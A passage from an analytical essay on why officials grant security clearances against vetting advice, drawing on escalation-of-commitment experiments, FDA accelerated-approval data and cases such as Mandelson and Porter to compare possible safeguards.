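If an official refuses a candidate before an appointment, the employer has to look for someone else. Refusing the same candidate after the appointment, on the same evidence, also means a public reversal, interrupted work and an angry superior.

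Suppose an official puts the chance of serious harm from a would-be ambassador at 10 per cent, and that harm rates 100 points on some scale. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm from clearing the candidate is then 10 points. The harm from refusing depends on when the official refuses.

| Cost of refusing | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Settling for the second choice | 4 | 4 |
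| Finding that person | 2 | 2 |
| Public reversal | 0 | 5 |
| Lost work | 0 | 3 |
| A superior's displeasure | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 16 |

Before the announcement, refusing clearance loses the official 6 points and granting it loses an expected 10, so the official refuses. Afterwards, refusing loses 16 points, so the official grants clearance to the same person at the same estimated risk. The announcement raises the risk that the official will tolerate from 6 to 16 per cent.

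The late approval may be sensible. Even if the official leaves out a superior's displeasure, which does not harm the country, refusing still carries a penalty of 14 points. The mistake, if there was one, was announcing the appointment before the vetting.

Whether it was a mistake to announce the appointment before vetting depends on how likely the vetting was to find something. Clearing this candidate scores 4 points lower than an early refusal would have. If one candidate in ten turns out like this, announcing first loses 0.4 points on average, and a few weeks' head start could easily outweigh that. If one in two does, the average loss is 2 points. Mandelson's business connections made difficult findings more likely than usual, so he was a poor candidate to announce before vetting.

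Real officials probably also weigh the two sides less fairly than the official in this example. The problems caused by refusing a clearance are immediate and nearly certain, while the harm from granting one may never happen, or may surface years later when somebody else is in charge. Fuchs confessed more than eight years after he joined the British project.

### Experiments on escalation of commitment

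So far the official has read the evidence the same way both times. Psychologists have found that people may also read evidence more favorably once they have made a choice. They call the wider tendency to persist with a failing course of action "escalation of commitment".

Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) tested this on 298 business students. Some chose one of three candidates for promotion, and the rest heard that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then read two years of poor results for the promoted employee. Students who had made the choice rated the employee more highly.

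That design could not show which group was wrong, since the students who inherited the employee might have been too harsh. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, dealt with this by adding outside graders. They recruited 384 students in Barcelona and made 120 of them managers. Each manager picked one employee from a personality questionnaire, and also received one they had passed over and one they had no part in choosing. The employees answered two questions about a business case. Their manager and three graders who did not know who had picked whom each marked the answers out of 100.

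In the basic version of the experiment, managers gave their own picks 72 on average, while outside graders gave the same answers 56. Managers also graded the other employees higher than the outside graders did, but only by 5 or 6 points, so having picked someone added about 10 points.

Colleagues who had no part in the choice also favoured the employees the manager had picked. Outside graders gave both the picked and the passed-over employees 56, but colleagues gave the picked employees 67 and the others 53. This matters for any safeguard that relies on a second opinion from inside the organisation. The Foreign Office's security staff had not chosen Mandelson, but they knew who had. Students marking a business case are very different from professional security staff, though.

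In another version, managers' pay depended on the marks that the outside graders gave their employees, and the managers no longer favoured their own picks. But there were weak signs that they marked down the people they had passed over, so the pay may have shifted the bias instead of removing it.

The evidence on this second bias is mixed. In *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) had 210 people choose between two candidates for a sales job and later rate how someone performed. Raters inflated their ratings of the person they had selected but did not penalise the one they had rejected. Schoorman (1988), as described by Angelovski and colleagues, found both biases among supervisors in a large public organisation, though the penalty was weaker. That study is the closest to government vetting, but it had no outside standard to check the ratings against.

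Related research deals with sunk costs, meaning money, time or effort that nobody can get back. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combines 98 estimates and finds clear evidence that money already spent makes people more likely to carry on. An economics education did not reliably prevent this. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pools 20 experiments and reports a large effect that is stronger for IT projects, so software such as Grok calls for particular care. Sunk costs are only one possible reason people carry on, and *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews many others.

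There are reasons to discount these findings for senior officials. Roth and colleagues found a stronger effect among students and young people, and much of the experimental evidence comes from them. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, which started the field, has also replicated poorly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat it, one with mixed results and one that failed.

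None of these experiments involved vetting, where the person who chooses the candidate is often not the person who judges the risk. The research fits Groves best, since he picked Oppenheimer and then cleared him. It fits Robbins less well, because he inherited Starmer's choice. The obvious drawbacks of refusing probably mattered more to him than any attachment to Mandelson.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

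Nobody has counted what happens to people who get access early and against advice, but such counts exist for medicines approved early. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company shows that its drug affects an early measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do better. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails, much as an agency can withdraw an interim clearance.

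*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), found that the FDA had approved 278 applications by this route up to the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of them, and 35 of the 104 had missed an original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

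The FDA replied that few drugs stay unconfirmed permanently. Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* reports that, according to agency officials, only 6 per cent of the products approved at least ten years earlier were still on sale without confirmation. Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which companies can hardly test on patients unless there is an attack.

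Cancer drugs have the clearest outcomes. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 approvals granted between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had confirmed 102 of them, 30 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still open. About 23 per cent of the settled cases therefore failed, compared with the roughly 2 per cent of American clearance cases that end unfavourably. Early access to a cancer drug is much riskier than an ordinary interim clearance, though patients with few other treatments may have good reason to accept the risk.

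Confirmation took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the time of approval and 5.6 years when it was not. A company may start trials sooner for drugs it believes in, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. Tibau and colleagues also found that drugs shown to prolong life reached full approval faster, in 2.2 years compared with 3.7. They suggest that patients and doctors treat a long delay as a warning sign.

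If vetting staff process the easy cases first, as reportedly happened at the White House, difficult cases will be overrepresented among the people who have waited longest on interim clearances.

The FDA has also gone against its own advisers. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found three that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. Two of the three are now off the market, and the third drug's trial is late. Three drugs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but their outcomes are known, while nobody seems to have checked what happened to the 25 people on Newbold's list.

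Congress changed the law on accelerated drug approval in December 2022. Some companies had enrolled no patients in their follow-up trials more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial*. The amended law, *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* in the U.S. Code, allows the FDA to require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, the FDA must set the trial's conditions, which may include a target completion date. If it requires no trial, it must publish its reasons.

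Congress also made withdrawal quicker. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the FDA had taken 207 days to review Makena, a drug against premature birth, and more than four times as long to withdraw it. A company can still appeal, either to the head of the FDA or to someone who took no part in the proposal to withdraw.

It is too early to say how well the new law works. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, a 2026 paper, reports 18 overdue trials among 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation. That is 27 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the inspector general's earlier count, but that count covered all kinds of drugs, and the FDA approved some of the 67 before the law changed.

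The drug figures are better evidence about missed deadlines in vetting than about how much damage early access does. A failed drug trial produces a result that everyone can read, but a leak may stay hidden for decades. A drug company also runs its own trial and earns money while the trial drags on, whereas most people on interim clearances cannot slow down their investigators. Natalie Harp, who reportedly left her forms unfinished for more than a year, may be an exception.

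### What each safeguard would have caught

| Safeguard | Where it would probably have made a difference | What it would have missed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting before the announcement | Mandelson; perhaps Feldstein | Fuchs, whom MI5 had already checked | Posts stay empty |
| Automatic expiry | Porter | Oppenheimer and Mandelson, who had full clearances; Feldstein, who had none | Slow vetting cuts off honest people |
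| Written reasons | Perhaps Kushner's final clearance | Porter and Feldstein, whom nobody formally cleared | A single line can satisfy the rule |
| A decider separate from the sponsor | Mandelson; Kushner's SCI access | Feldstein, whom the Shin Bet had refused | Too much caution |
| Notice to an outside body | The 2025 list; Kushner's final clearance | Porter, since there was no override to report | Leaders may ignore it |

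**Vetting before the announcement** removes the last three drawbacks in the ambassador example, so the official compares 6 points with 10 and refuses. It would have been practical for Mandelson, whose vetting took 36 days. It is harder for a new American president, because full investigations take longer than the 73 days Trump had between his 2016 election and his inauguration. Even so, the FBI's first adverse report on Porter came 42 days after he started. If Trump had picked him within a month of the election and the FBI had worked at the same speed, the report would have arrived before Porter started work.

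**Automatic expiry** suits cases like Porter's, where nobody makes a decision, because access ends unless somebody signs to continue it. A target date alone is much weaker, as the 35 overdue drug applications show, because a drug stays on sale after the date passes unless the FDA or the company acts. But the limit has to allow enough time for vetting. Contractors' staff now wait 243 days on average for a Top Secret clearance, so a 180-day limit with no extension would leave a typical employee idle for about two months.

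Having to give written reasons would seldom have stopped someone determined to override advice. Groves gave his reason and cleared Oppenheimer anyway. The requirement might have helped Robbins, because he would have had to read UKSV's assessment to answer it in writing. The FDA's records also had gaps. The inspector general found meetings with a drug company that appeared to be missing from one file. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that experts at a National Academies meeting wanted the agency to explain its decision publicly each time it approved a drug with no trial under way.

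Clearance decisions have the best record in these cases when a separate body makes them. The CIA, which did not depend on Kushner's work, withheld SCI access from him for months after the White House had cleared him. UKSV would have refused Mandelson clearance, though only narrowly, if the decision had been up to it.

Separation works partly because the security body ignores costs that fall on others. In the ambassador example, a body that looked only at the risk would refuse clearance, while one that also weighed the public reversal and the lost work would still approve it. Looking only at the risk would also mean refusing many useful people. Separation also requires the security body to have some control over what happens after its decision, which the Shin Bet apparently lacked with Feldstein.

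**Notice to an outside body** adds a penalty for approving. If telling Congress about an override causes 7 points of embarrassment, the total penalty for clearing the ambassador is 17 points, and the official refuses again. A leader with a good reason would accept the embarrassment. The weakness is enforcement, as Congress found when it ordered a report on White House clearances in 2018.

### The case against strict rules

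Strict rules would sometimes exclude the best person for the job. If the army's security officers could have vetoed Oppenheimer, Los Alamos would have lost its director mid-war. Robbins's worry about turning away diplomats with complicated lives applies equally to the scientists and executives whom governments say they want to recruit.

Delay also does harm. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that accelerated approval brings important drugs to patients about three years earlier than ordinary approval would. Some of those patients could not have waited. Hardly anyone counts the equivalent losses from delay in government.

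The drug law suggests that firmer rules can leave a fast route open. The FDA had granted 14 accelerated approvals in 2025 by early December, according to its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. The agency's draft guidance on trials also allows for exceptions. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* gives the example of rare diseases, where a company may struggle to start a trial before approval.

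The hardest objection to answer is that giving a vetting office the last word could let unelected adjudicators decide who advises an elected leader, on evidence that neither the leader's supporters nor the candidate may see. Vetting offices can also mistake disagreement for disloyalty, as the 1954 charge about Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb suggests.

This is a strong argument against giving vetting officials a veto, but a much weaker one against requiring written reasons or notice, because the leader still chooses. Voters can hardly judge that choice if neither they nor their representatives know it went against advice. With notice, however, a hostile legislator might leak the candidate's debts or affairs to the newspapers. Governments could reduce that risk by notifying a small committee that already handles secrets, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, and telling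 it which kind of concern the leader overruled without sending the file.
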